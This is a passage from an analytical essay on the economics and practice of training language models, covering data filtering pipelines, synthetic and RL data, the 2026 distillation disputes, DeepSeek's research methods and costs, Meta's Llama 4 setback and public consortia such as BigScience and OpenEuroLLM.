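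The learning took time. At 723 tokens per second per chip, 4,096 chips could process the 15 trillion tokens in 59 days, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days realistic after overheads, and even that assumes an environment already in working order. Over 90 days, average utilisation falls to about 21%. A similar calculation for OPT, over its whole calendar time, gives roughly 20%, while the figure for Llama 3 would be at least 34%. The documented gap between a good and a mediocre operation is therefore less than a factor of two, smaller than the factor of 2.7 in the previous section's invented example. The true gap may be wider, because teams that gave up rarely publish their logs.

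Utilisation also doesn't reveal the more worrying mistakes. The seeding bug in SmolLM3 would have wasted almost half the value of the run without slowing it down. The low learning rate in Apertus may have done similar damage, though how much is unknown. These records suggest that engineers in a country that wants a competent model from scratch can learn to keep utilisation high in less than a year, but they probably need to train more than one model to learn to recognise when a fast, stable run has something wrong with it.

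## How raw material becomes training data

Hugging Face's estimate that a large run needs two or three people does not include data preparation. That work takes a long time and is probably the part of training where skill most clearly substitutes for chips. Two teams can download the same web archive, train the same model for the same number of steps, and get very different results because one picked better text.

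### Experiments that change only the data

Comparing finished models reveals little about their data, because developers usually change the architecture, compute and text all at once. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed everything except the text. It provided 240 trillion tokens of raw text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web, and a set training recipe for each of five compute budgets. Anyone could filter the text in a new way, train a model with the recipe and compare scores. The main score averages 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

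The smallest of these runs takes 26 hours on one H100 chip, which costs about $80 at an assumed $3 per hour. Across ten ways of preparing the data, scores at that size correlated at 0.84 with those of models trained on nearly 300 times the compute. A group with very few chips can therefore do useful research on data.

Small tests can mislead, though, because a full-size training run repeats its best text several times, while a short test uses only fresh text. This makes a tiny, excellent dataset look better than it is. The American company Reflection corrected for this when it developed its open-weight model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its engineers shrank every source in proportion to the length of the test, so that text recurred as often in the small models' training as it would in the large model's.

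### From web pages to text

Reflection started with 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl and outside suppliers. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used 104 snapshots of Common Crawl for its open Olmo 3 models and ran its own crawler to collect academic PDFs. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the crawler identified itself, followed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not go behind paywalls. Collection fails mainly by missing text. If a newspaper blocks crawlers or a library has never scanned its books, no later step can recover that text.

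A web page arrives as code, and an extraction program has to find the article among the menus and adverts. Common Crawl supplies text that it has already extracted, but Li and colleagues found that models trained on it scored 20.7, against 24.1 and 24.5 for models trained on text from two better extraction programs. The better programs needed no extra web pages or AI chips. Many extractors also mangle formulas and program code, so Reflection wrote its own. In tests for *FLUX* (2026), however, aggressive rule-based filtering later removed much of the advantage that a better extractor had given.

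Next, a small classifier labels each document's language. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a standard English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens in a sample of Common Crawl. Mistakes at this step hurt small languages most, because a classifier trained on little Danish or Norwegian will often confuse the two. Later filters may also contain rules that only suit English, without anyone noticing. One common rule discards any document with fewer than two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with". A good Finnish newspaper article would fail it, so a national team that borrows an English pipeline has to rewrite such rules or lose nearly all its data.

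### How much text survives

The web contains a huge number of duplicate documents. Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can reduce each document to a short code and compare the codes. For near-copies, engineers compute a signature from each document's overlapping runs of words and compare only documents whose signatures partly match, because comparing every pair among billions is infeasible. Requiring too much similarity before removing a document leaves in pages built from one template, while requiring too little removes useful variants.

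The counts for Olmo 3's web text show how little is left at the end:

| Step | Documents left (billions) | Removed at this step | Share of original left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from Common Crawl | 252.6 | – | 100% |
| Rules against spam, odd lengths, repetition and non-English text | 38.8 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Exact copies | 12.8 | 67% | 5.1% |
| Near-copies | 9.8 | 23% | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages | 9.7 | 14% of the text | 3.8% |
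| Selection by topic and quality | at most 3.15 | at least 67% | about 1.2% |

Reflection kept rather more. It had 111 trillion tokens of English and technical web text after removing exact copies. Removing near-copies cut this to 52.7 trillion, rule-based filters cut it to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion, or 8.8% of the starting amount.

Researchers disagree about how far to take deduplication. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a substantial loss in performance when documents with much the same meaning stay in the data. Li and colleagues had earlier removed such documents and saw the score fall from 27.5 to 27.1. The two teams used different pipelines, and the 0.4-point drop is small enough to be noise.

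### Choosing good text

Rules can filter out obvious junk, but they can't separate clear explanations from empty ones. Developers therefore train a classifier on examples of good and ordinary text, score every document with it, and keep the highest-scoring ones. This step mattered most in the *DataComp-LM* experiments. Selecting pages by how many other pages linked to them gave a worse result (26.1) than no selection (27.5). Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6. The best result, 30.2, came from a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of words.

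The examples used to train the classifier matter more than how sophisticated it is. When Wikipedia articles served as the examples of good text, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data scored 35.7. When the examples were answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit, it scored 41.0. Few people would have guessed this, and Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use. A data team learns what works by running experiments, which is one reason a ministry cannot simply appoint a panel of scholars to select the texts.

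Standard filters also discard valuable material. Reflection's engineers sorted technical pages into separate streams before filtering them. They then calculated that a widely used set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the mathematics, code and science they had kept from the web. That came to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the distinct text in Beam's training mixture.

### What better data is worth in chips

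Gains in benchmark scores are hard to compare with gains from hardware, so Reflection converts them into compute. It fits a scaling law to models trained on the old data and uses it to estimate how much compute training on that data would have taken to reach the new result. Dividing this estimate by the compute actually used gives the compute multiplier.

Li and colleagues' results imply a multiplier, although they did not calculate one. They compared their own dataset with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token collection of web text that Hugging Face released in 2024. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.1 after training on 140 billion tokens of their text, while the same kind of model scored 41.9 after training on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

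| Comparison | What changed | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| *DataComp-LM*'s dataset against FineWeb-Edu | The selection of web text | more than 2 |
| Reflection's quality classifier against *DataComp-LM*'s | The ranking of the same web text | 1.35 |
| Repeating Reflection's best pages more often | How often the model reads each page | about 1.1 |
| *DataComp-LM*'s 7B model against Llama 3 8B | Everything | up to 6.6 |

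The last row is the figure people usually quote, but it is the least informative. The two models had similar average scores, but different teams trained them with different recipes, and the *DataComp-LM* model was weak at code and mathematics. The first three rows come from controlled tests. Their product is about 3, the same as the invented recipe gain in the national lab example, but this is only a rough guide because the tests used different models and measures.

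The best evidence that the gains from filtering shrink as compute grows comes from Mohri and colleagues. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on many passes over a sample of 670 million tokens, either unfiltered or after applying one of five standard filters. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. They could even learn from pages with shuffled words, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

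From larger samples, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of *DataComp-LM*'s 240-trillion-token pool might beat training on a filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 26,000 times the compute of the largest Llama 3, so filtering is still worthwhile for now, and an extrapolation that long may well be wrong. But Reflection saw the same tendency at practical sizes, where its smallest test models did best on the top three of 20 quality bands and its largest on the top six. Careful selection therefore seems to be worth more to a country with few chips than to a leading lab.

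### Mixing the sources

Developers must then combine the cleaned text into a mixture with a set share for each source, such as web pages, code and papers. The Allen Institute's team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula that predicted test results from the shares. It then searched for the best mixture that did not repeat any source more than about four to seven times. When the team tested the new web mixture with 1-billion-parameter models, it did better than the natural mixture on 41 of 54 tasks and only slightly worse on the rest.

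Adding reputable sources to web text does not always improve a model. When Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to badly filtered web text, the model's score rose by as much as 2.2 points, but the same addition to their best web text lowered the score by 1.2 points.

### Late-stage and synthetic data

Near the end of pretraining, many developers switch to a much smaller collection of their best material, a stage called midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture had 100 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in the stage before. Much of the mixture was synthetic, often made by having a model rewrite a web page as a worked problem or a set of questions and answers.

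The Allen Institute's team tested each candidate source by training a partly trained model on about 10 billion more tokens, usually half from the new source and half from the web. For mathematics, it ran about 80 of these tests on 25 sources and kept five. One test on a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 300 H100-hours, so 80 would cost about $70,000.

| Synthetic source | Gain on MATH (contest problems) | Gain on GSM8K (school word problems) |
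|---|---|---|
| Dolmino Math | +10.4 points | +38.2 points |
| TinyMATH | +13.2 | +13.9 |
| CraneMath | +18.5 | +27.4 |
| MegaMatt | +8.0 | +13.0 |

These are large gains for a few billion tokens, but they overstate the general benefit. The team measured them against the model before the extra training, so part of each gain may come from training longer rather than from the choice of data. TinyMATH also consists of variations on the practice problems published with MATH, so training on it is close to preparing for that specific test.

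Synthetic text can also do harm. Of the five kinds of synthetic text in Nvidia's Nemotron collection, the question-and-answer pairs helped, while the other four did worse than natural web text. The usual problems are invented facts and a narrow range of styles. Reflection used several open models in different roles for Beam's midtraining data so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. It checked results by calculation or by running code wherever it could.

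### Tasks and practice environments

The last kind of data is the reinforcement learning environment, where a model learns from graded attempts at a task instead of imitating text. An environment consists of the task, the tools for attempting it (such as a copy of a software project) and a program or model that grades the outcome. The raw material may be a bug report from a public code archive or a problem written by a chemist. If the grader accepts wrong answers, the model being trained learns to produce them. For programming problems that had solutions but no tests, Reflection built tests from cases where several solutions agreed, then checked that trusted solutions passed and known bad ones failed.

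A task must also suit the model's ability. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn nothing if all of them get the same grade. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of learning nothing from n attempts is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model attempts a task eight times, the chance that all eight attempts get the same result is less than 1% for a task it solves half the time, but 92% for a task it solves once in a hundred tries. When training works by comparing attempts, identical results give the model nothing to learn from. An environment loses its value as the model improves and starts to solve its tasks nearly every time, so the developer has to keep buying or building harder ones.

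This stage also uses many chips. Reflection's main reinforcement-learning run produced more than 100 million attempts on about 10,500 chips over four weeks. That is about seven million chip-hours, compared with about four million for pretraining, and the model was still improving when the run ended.

A government has no obvious domestic supplier of such tasks. Stasenko and Langlais complain that Europe has no data market to supply its labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes data work as a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and predicts that Chinese suppliers will appear wherever labs want to buy. If suppliers do follow customers, that may explain Europe's missing market, and a country with one lab will have few suppliers. South Korea subsidises data as well as chips in its national model competition, but most countries' plans concentrate on hardware.

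### Models that prepare data for other models

Developers now use existing models for much of the work at almost every step. Reflection built its quality classifier by having a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents, then training a small classifier to apply the same judgements to the whole collection. On a set of deliberately tricky pages, where guessing would score 0.5, this classifier scored 0.91, compared with 0.65 for *DataComp-LM*'s and 0.52 for FineWeb-Edu's. The Allen Institute used Google's Gemma to find private information in PDFs, Alibaba's Qwen to rewrite mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into quizzes.

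A better model grades more accurately and writes harder problems with correct solutions. A leading lab can use its own unreleased models for this, while everyone else has to use what others publish or sell.

Open-weight models weaken this advantage considerably. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best of them are now strong enough for open developers to do without Claude or GPT as teachers. American labs also use Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began post-training with examples generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Using GPT or Claude outputs in the same way would have broken their owners' terms. Licences can also restrict the use of open models' outputs. The Allen Institute used Qwen to rebuild one mathematics collection because the original, generated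 with Meta's Llama, carried extra restrictions.

A small country can thus enter the loop without a frontier model of its own, but only with a foreign teacher model. Stasenko and Langlais call Europe's reliance on Chinese models for this work a deepening and largely unnoticed dependence. If Chinese developers stopped releasing new models, a dependent lab's teacher would slowly go out of date.

### Small languages, archives and copyright

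Suppose the whole web contains 100 billion tokens in some national language. If the text survives filtering at the same rate as Reflection's English and technical pages, 8.8 billion remain. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after a model reads the same text about four times, so the useful total is about 35 billion tokens. *DataComp-LM* gives a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which means a 7-billion-parameter model needs 140 billion tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 trillion. The national language could supply a quarter of the tokens for the smaller model and 2.5% for the larger one. Either model would have to learn most of what it knows from text in other languages and apply it in the national language.

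Archives can add text, but converting scans to text also requires AI chips. Reflection reads PDFs with a model that processes page images, and it sometimes repeats a line endlessly or produces text for a blank page. Engineers built separate detectors for both faults and discarded documents in which the model's average confidence was below 0.8. Old typefaces and faded newsprint would probably fail such checks more often than modern papers. Broadcasts first need speech recognition, which is less reliable in languages with few transcribed recordings.

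Privacy also limits which documents can be used. The Allen Institute's team considered whether each type of document was meant for the public, and removed 4.9% of its PDFs because they contained personal information. People had put these files on the open web, and the share would surely be far higher in court records or health archives.

Governments often hold material without owning the rights to it. National libraries keep copies of books whose copyright belongs to publishers, and a public broadcaster may have licensed music or film only for broadcast. In the EU, a 2019 directive allows developers to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right. A public project will face more pressure than a private one to respect every reservation, and it cannot easily keep its sources secret.

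The Swiss model Apertus took on both obligations. Its developers gave about 40% of the training text to languages other than English and removed material from websites that had since opted out. In the Allen Institute's tests, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 61.9 in mathematics and 39.7 in code, while the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 39.7 and 23.3. Olmo used about a sixth as much training compute. The tests did not measure ability in Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages. Most of the gap in scores probably comes from the large share of mathematics and code late in Olmo's training, rather than from Apertus's language coverage and removal of opted-out material.

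### Whether exclusive national data helps at the frontier

The evidence suggests that a country's archives, health records or broadcasts would not give its model an advantage in general ability that foreign labs cannot copy, though politicians sometimes suggest they could. A library of two million books, at 100,000 tokens each, would hold 200 billion tokens, or about 1.5% of the distinct text in Beam's mixture. Reflection had 1.7 trillion tokens of web text in languages other than English but trained on only 1.2 trillion of them. Li and colleagues also found that well-regarded sources do not reliably improve a mixture.

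A small dataset can improve a model, as Olmo 3's gains in mathematics came from a few billion tokens. But the team designed those tokens to teach a skill, whereas a country's archive mostly records facts. Training on the archive would make a model better at the country's history, law and dialects, which is a good reason to use it, but scores on standard tests would barely rise.

Records that include outcomes look more promising. An engineering fault with its eventual diagnosis, or a patent application with the examiner's decision, could become a task with a checkable answer. A state may have millions of such records. I know of no large-scale test of this approach, and experts would still have to turn the records into fair tasks.

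### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies. The developer benefits from someone else's data work without having to hire the experts who did it. "Distillation" once referred to a technique for copying the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that today's practice is better described as synthetic data.

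In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were doing this through elaborate pipelines, according to written testimony by Mahmood. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models, but objected that these companies had broken its terms and regional restrictions.

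Anthropic's later figures were higher, at more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies. In their advisory, they called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. They added that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained this way.

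China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). When American officials accused Moonshot of IP theft over its Kimi K3 model in July, several outside researchers expressed doubts, citing the lack of evidence and the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). At the end of September, OpenAI nevertheless accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

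The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, an assumed but modest figure, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would give 151 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the tokens used to pretrain Beam, but more than Olmo 3's entire midtraining mixture. It is enough to matter late in training, when a few billion well-chosen tokens can raise a score by ten points or more.

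Distillation would not replace the rest of the work. A developer that distils still has to pretrain its model or start from someone else's, and reinforcement learning still needs chips and environments. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that outputs from frontier models give a new model an excellent start in reasoning, but that Chinese progress would not slow much without them. Interconnected expects that losing them would cause a temporary setback, worst for independent labs that lack the data of a large technology company. Both views are informed opinions, not measurements, and the advisory's claim about "the core" also appears to be an informed opinion, as far as the public evidence goes.

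Better evidence may come soon. In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. If Chinese developers rely mainly on distillation, their models trained after that date should fall noticeably further behind, unless the developers switch to distilling other models.

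## How research groups find a training recipe and keep it

A developer that distils a stronger model gets that model's answers but learns little about how the other lab chose its architecture, data mixture or learning rate. To train the next model, the developer still needs its own recipe and people who know why its choices were made. Research groups build up both by repeating the same cycle of experiments for years.

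### From a proposed change to the next model

The cycle starts when someone proposes a change to the recipe. The group tests the change in an ablation on a small model and, if it helps, repeats the test on a larger one. The group then adopts or drops the change and records why. It then trains the next full-size model, whose faults suggest what to try next.

DeepSeek developed its version of the mixture of experts this way. Its design gave each layer many small experts instead of a few large ones, and had some of them process every token. The researchers first compared this design with others in a model of 2 billion parameters. They then trained one with 16 billion, which matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the compute (a multiplier of 2.5), and ran a preliminary test at 145 billion. They published these results in January 2024, and DeepSeek's next flagship, V2, used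 the design that May. According to the company's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 still uses it with only minor adjustments.

The larger test is necessary because some changes help small models and harm big ones. Hyper-Connections, a technique from outside DeepSeek, widens the channel that carries information from one layer to the next. DeepSeek's researchers found that it often made training unstable when they stacked many layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix, so small enlargements compound. If every matrix enlarged the signal by 5%, ten layers would enlarge it 1.6 times, but the 61 layers of the largest V4 model would enlarge it about 20 times, so a test on a shallow model could easily miss the problem. To prevent it, DeepSeek allowed only matrices that have no negative entries and in which every row and every column adds up to one, since such a matrix cannot enlarge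 the signal.

Suppose a group adopts 20 changes that each seem to raise effective compute by 5%. If all of them work at full size, the combined multiplier is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. If five of them instead lower effective compute by 5% each at full size, the multiplier is only about 1.6. Much of a good group's value therefore comes from rejecting changes that would do harm at full size.

A test also has to run long enough. Before training V3 in 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens each, and the losses stayed within 0.25% of each other. The larger 8-bit test alone took roughly 3% of the compute V3 later used. A test of that length would probably have caught the 8-bit fault that the Swiss team behind Apertus discovered only during its main run.

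The cycle can fail at any step. A group under pressure to announce something may skip the larger test and scale up too early. When two teams in a company back rival designs, a manager may favor the more senior team or combine the designs to avoid conflict. If nobody has decided whether the model should excel at code, conversation or two dozen languages, researchers have no agreed score for judging ablations. When people leave after a single project, they take most of the group's knowledge of failed ideas with them, because published reports mainly describe what worked.

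### DeepSeek's money and its staff

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng that trades with computer models. High-Flyer had bought chips for its own research for years, and by 2021 it had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. The United States restricted sales of that chip to China in October 2022. The fund announced a separate AI company in April 2023 and registered it as DeepSeek in July. DeepSeek's team was small, but the business site Huxiu, in *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026), reports that High-Flyer's money and stockpiled chips supported its early research, and that the fund was said to manage more than 70 billion yuan and earn about 5 billion yuan (some $700 million) a year.

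A former intern, Chi Yu, described the first year to China Newsweek for *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026). Chi joined in July 2023 as a first-year doctoral student, after three interviews and a hard written test. Nobody at the company was working on reinforcement learning, and Liang asked Chi to teach him. Chi alone built the first version of the reinforcement learning software, and Liang assigned more researchers to the work after it proved effective. At weekly meetings, staff reported on each part of the training process and Liang pressed them on technical details. Few people shared the chips, so each had a lot of compute.

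Liang preferred ability and curiosity to experience. He hired mainly new graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities, and paid better than many competitors. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said researchers could use the training cluster without asking for approval. He also said that one of V2's main innovations, a memory-saving form of attention, began as a single young researcher's idea, and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

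Liang gave a fuller account to investors at a private meeting in May 2026. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the leaked transcript as genuine. According to the extracts in Ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek sets no performance targets, tries to leave half of each employee's time unassigned and rarely asks for overtime. Liang said that he seeks consensus and that his authority rests on it. He also limits the company to language models, reasoning and agents, leaving out video generation and 3D, which he considers irrelevant to general intelligence.

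These habits fit the research cycle well. Researchers use unassigned time to develop proposals, free access to chips lets them run a first test quickly, and a leader who asks detailed questions can reject weak results before the group puts more resources into them. A narrow aim also gives every ablation the same purpose. But Liang was describing his own company to people he wanted to raise money from, and Chi worked there for only one year, when it was much smaller. V4's technical report credits about 270 researchers and engineers.

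### Designing the model and the hardware together

After the 2022 restrictions, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips. Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on those links to carry tokens between chips. So for V3, DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could be sent to, and wrote its own communication code to move data while the chips were calculating.

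*DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule for when communication costs no extra time. Let C be a chip's peak operations per second and B the number of bytes per second its links can carry. The chip can hide all the communication behind calculation if

C ÷ B ≤ operations per token ÷ bytes per token

In the largest V4 model, sending one token to one expert requires 6hd operations and 3h bytes, where h is the width of the signal between layers and d is the width of the expert. That is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 when d is 3,072, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second needs links of about 163 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth beyond that is largely wasted, and DeepSeek advises chip makers not to keep adding it for its own sake.

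The researchers choose d, so a decision about the model partly determines which chips can train and run it efficiently. If a lab copies a published architecture onto a machine with slower links, its chips may sit idle while they wait for data. DeepSeek could make such trade-offs because the people designing the model worked closely with those writing the low-level chip code. In V4, it dropped V3's limit on how many servers each token could be sent to and redesigned how it split the work across chips.

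DeepSeek tested its new communication method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, where it made ordinary use of the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei said its chips also did part of the smaller V4 model's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek and Huawei worked together on running the model before its release, and that the leading Chinese models still depend on American chips for training.

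### What V3's stated cost leaves out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is the well-known $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this sum covered only the official training run, not earlier research and ablations. It also leaves out salaries and data. Buying the 2,048 chips at the earlier example's assumed price of $30,000 each would have cost $61 million.

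DeepSeek's V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in pretraining, a twelfth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3 and about half of what the Swiss team used for Apertus, yet it came close to the best closed models of its day. DeepSeek's advantage came from a recipe that needed fewer operations, not from faster hardware. Its chip-hours imply that each chip did useful work at about 35% of its 16-bit peak, slightly less than the 38–43% that Meta achieved with Llama 3, although V3 did most of its arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format.

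Finding that recipe took far more compute than using it. Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-class Nvidia chips. If it had owned all of them during the 16 months between V3 and V4, they could have supplied about 230 million chip-hours. At V3's speed, pretraining both V4 models would have taken about 10 million of those chip-hours, or 4%. The real share was probably higher, since the fleet must have grown during that period. The rest went to experiments, post-training and serving users, in proportions that DeepSeek has not disclosed.

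Huxiu estimates that one round of V4 training cost more than $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 250 million chip-hours, more than the whole fleet could have provided in those 16 months. If the figure is right, it must cover much more than a final training run, so it cannot be compared with V3's $5.6 million. Calculated the same way as V3's figure, the 10 million chip-hours of V4 pretraining would cost about $20 million.

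### DeepSeek's models up to V4

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining operations | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | Nov. 2023 | 67 billion (dense) | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10²³ | – |
| V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Mixture of experts; memory-saving attention |
| V3 | Dec. 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 8-bit training; predicting more than one token ahead |
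| V4-Flash | Apr. 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | New attention, layer connections and training algorithm |
| V4-Pro | Apr. 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Same as V4-Flash |

The operation counts in the table are based on six operations per active parameter per token. Training compute rose only twelvefold from the first model to V4-Pro, and even V4-Pro used about a quarter of the compute of the largest Llama 3. In January 2025, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1.

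DeepSeek reused much of V3's training recipe for V4. It kept V3's method of predicting extra tokens unchanged because the method had already worked well, and it also kept most of the tokenizer, the data preparation and the training software. Before post-training, V4-Flash did better than V3.2, an updated V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests, though it used about three quarters as much pretraining compute as V3. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to architecture, data and training methods together, but does not say how much each contributed.

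Loss spikes kept coming back during training, even after DeepSeek's engineers returned to earlier checkpoints. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers. The mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make these values worse. One remedy was to assign tokens using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This slows training by about 20%, so the software turns it on only when it detects a spike. The other remedy was to cap certain values inside each expert. Both worked, but DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why.

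The team also acknowledges that V4 is more complicated than it should be. To limit the risk of making so many changes, the team kept components that had passed preliminary tests. It plans to find out later which are necessary, so even a group with good habits does not finish every ablation before a deadline.

The results were strong but below the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by three to six months in reasoning. On July 31 it released an improved V4-Flash with the same architecture and better post-training. V4.1 Flash followed in September. Song (2026), in *压力给到梁文锋一边了*, notes that R1 ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2025, while the October update of V4.1 Flash ranked 14th. The comparison is a little unfair because Flash is DeepSeek's smaller model. But by mid-November, nearly seven months after V4, the company had not released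 a new Pro model.

From the second half of 2025, according to Huxiu, large companies were offering DeepSeek's main researchers packages worth tens of millions of yuan, and in some cases more than 100 million (about $15 million). Liang told investors that the stability of the team was the one interest he could not compromise on, and that this was why he was raising money, as Tencent Tech reports in *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June and at least 100 billion more in November, while Liang kept about 67% of the company, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). V4's author list marks ten people as having left, under 4% of the researchers and engineers. That is a low rate for a company whose researchers were receiving such large offers, though the list omits anyone who left before contributing to V4.

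### Meta's Llama 4

Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and had already trained Llama 3 successfully. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. The reception was poor. Meta had entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation in a popular chatbot ranking, where it came second, but the downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta never released Behemoth as planned.

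Maverick is a weak example of wasted compute, because its pretraining took only about two thirds as many operations as V3's. Meta spent most of its compute on Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters. Meta planned to train it on more than 30 trillion tokens, which would take at least 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 16 times V3's total. Meta trained Behemoth in 8-bit arithmetic on 32,000 chips and reported 390 trillion operations per second per chip, about 20% of the 8-bit peak. Llama 3's training had run at about the same speed per chip in 16-bit arithmetic, so the switch to 8 bits seems to have gained Meta very little.

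In July 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a detailed account of the failure. It reported that Meta had put some architectural choices into Behemoth without proper ablations, and had changed both its source of web data and the way the model assigned tokens to experts partway through the run. One of the architectural choices was a form of attention that divided long texts into separate blocks, which made it harder for the model to follow a long chain of reasoning. Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed the problem. SemiAnalysis attributed these problems to rival research directions and the lack of a leader able to choose between them. Meta has not confirmed this outside account, but it closely matches the pattern of premature scaling and internal politics.

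By May 2025, Meta had also lost 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper, published in 2023.

Meta responded by replacing much of the organisation. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals with some of the highest pay packages the industry had seen. The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta reported that its pretraining recipe, rebuilt over about nine months, reached Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute. Artificial Analysis placed Muse Spark just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

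A group with poor results can therefore acquire a good recipe in under a year if it can pay enough to hire people who have built one elsewhere. Meta changed its leaders, staff and methods almost at once, so it is unclear which change contributed most to its recovery. But it had plenty of chips before and after, which suggests that a shortage of chips had not held it back.

### Public consortia

BigScience, the international group behind the open model BLOOM, brought together more than 1,000 researchers for about a year starting in 2021. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and France granted time on a public supercomputer. Besides building a strong model, the group wanted to cover 46 languages, study the ethics of data collection and let academics see how such models are made. It achieved many of these aims, and BLOOM showed that a public project could train a model the size of GPT-3 and give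 it away.

BigScience's main technical error was training a model too large for its amount of text, and the project's structure made this hard to correct. A company with its own cluster could have started a better-proportioned model a few months after the corrected scaling law appeared. BigScience had one grant for one large run, its members had jobs to return to, and it did not train a successor of that size. Hugging Face outlasted the project, kept some of its people, and went on to train other models, including SmolLM3.

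OpenEuroLLM, which has 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million over three years, follows the research cycle. According to its *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the partners spent the first year training models with 2 billion parameters. Some were trained on 100 billion tokens and serve as baselines in different languages. Others were trained on 4 trillion tokens to test how much text to use from each language. The consortium plans to use the results when it scales up, first to an 8-billion-parameter model and then to a larger one.

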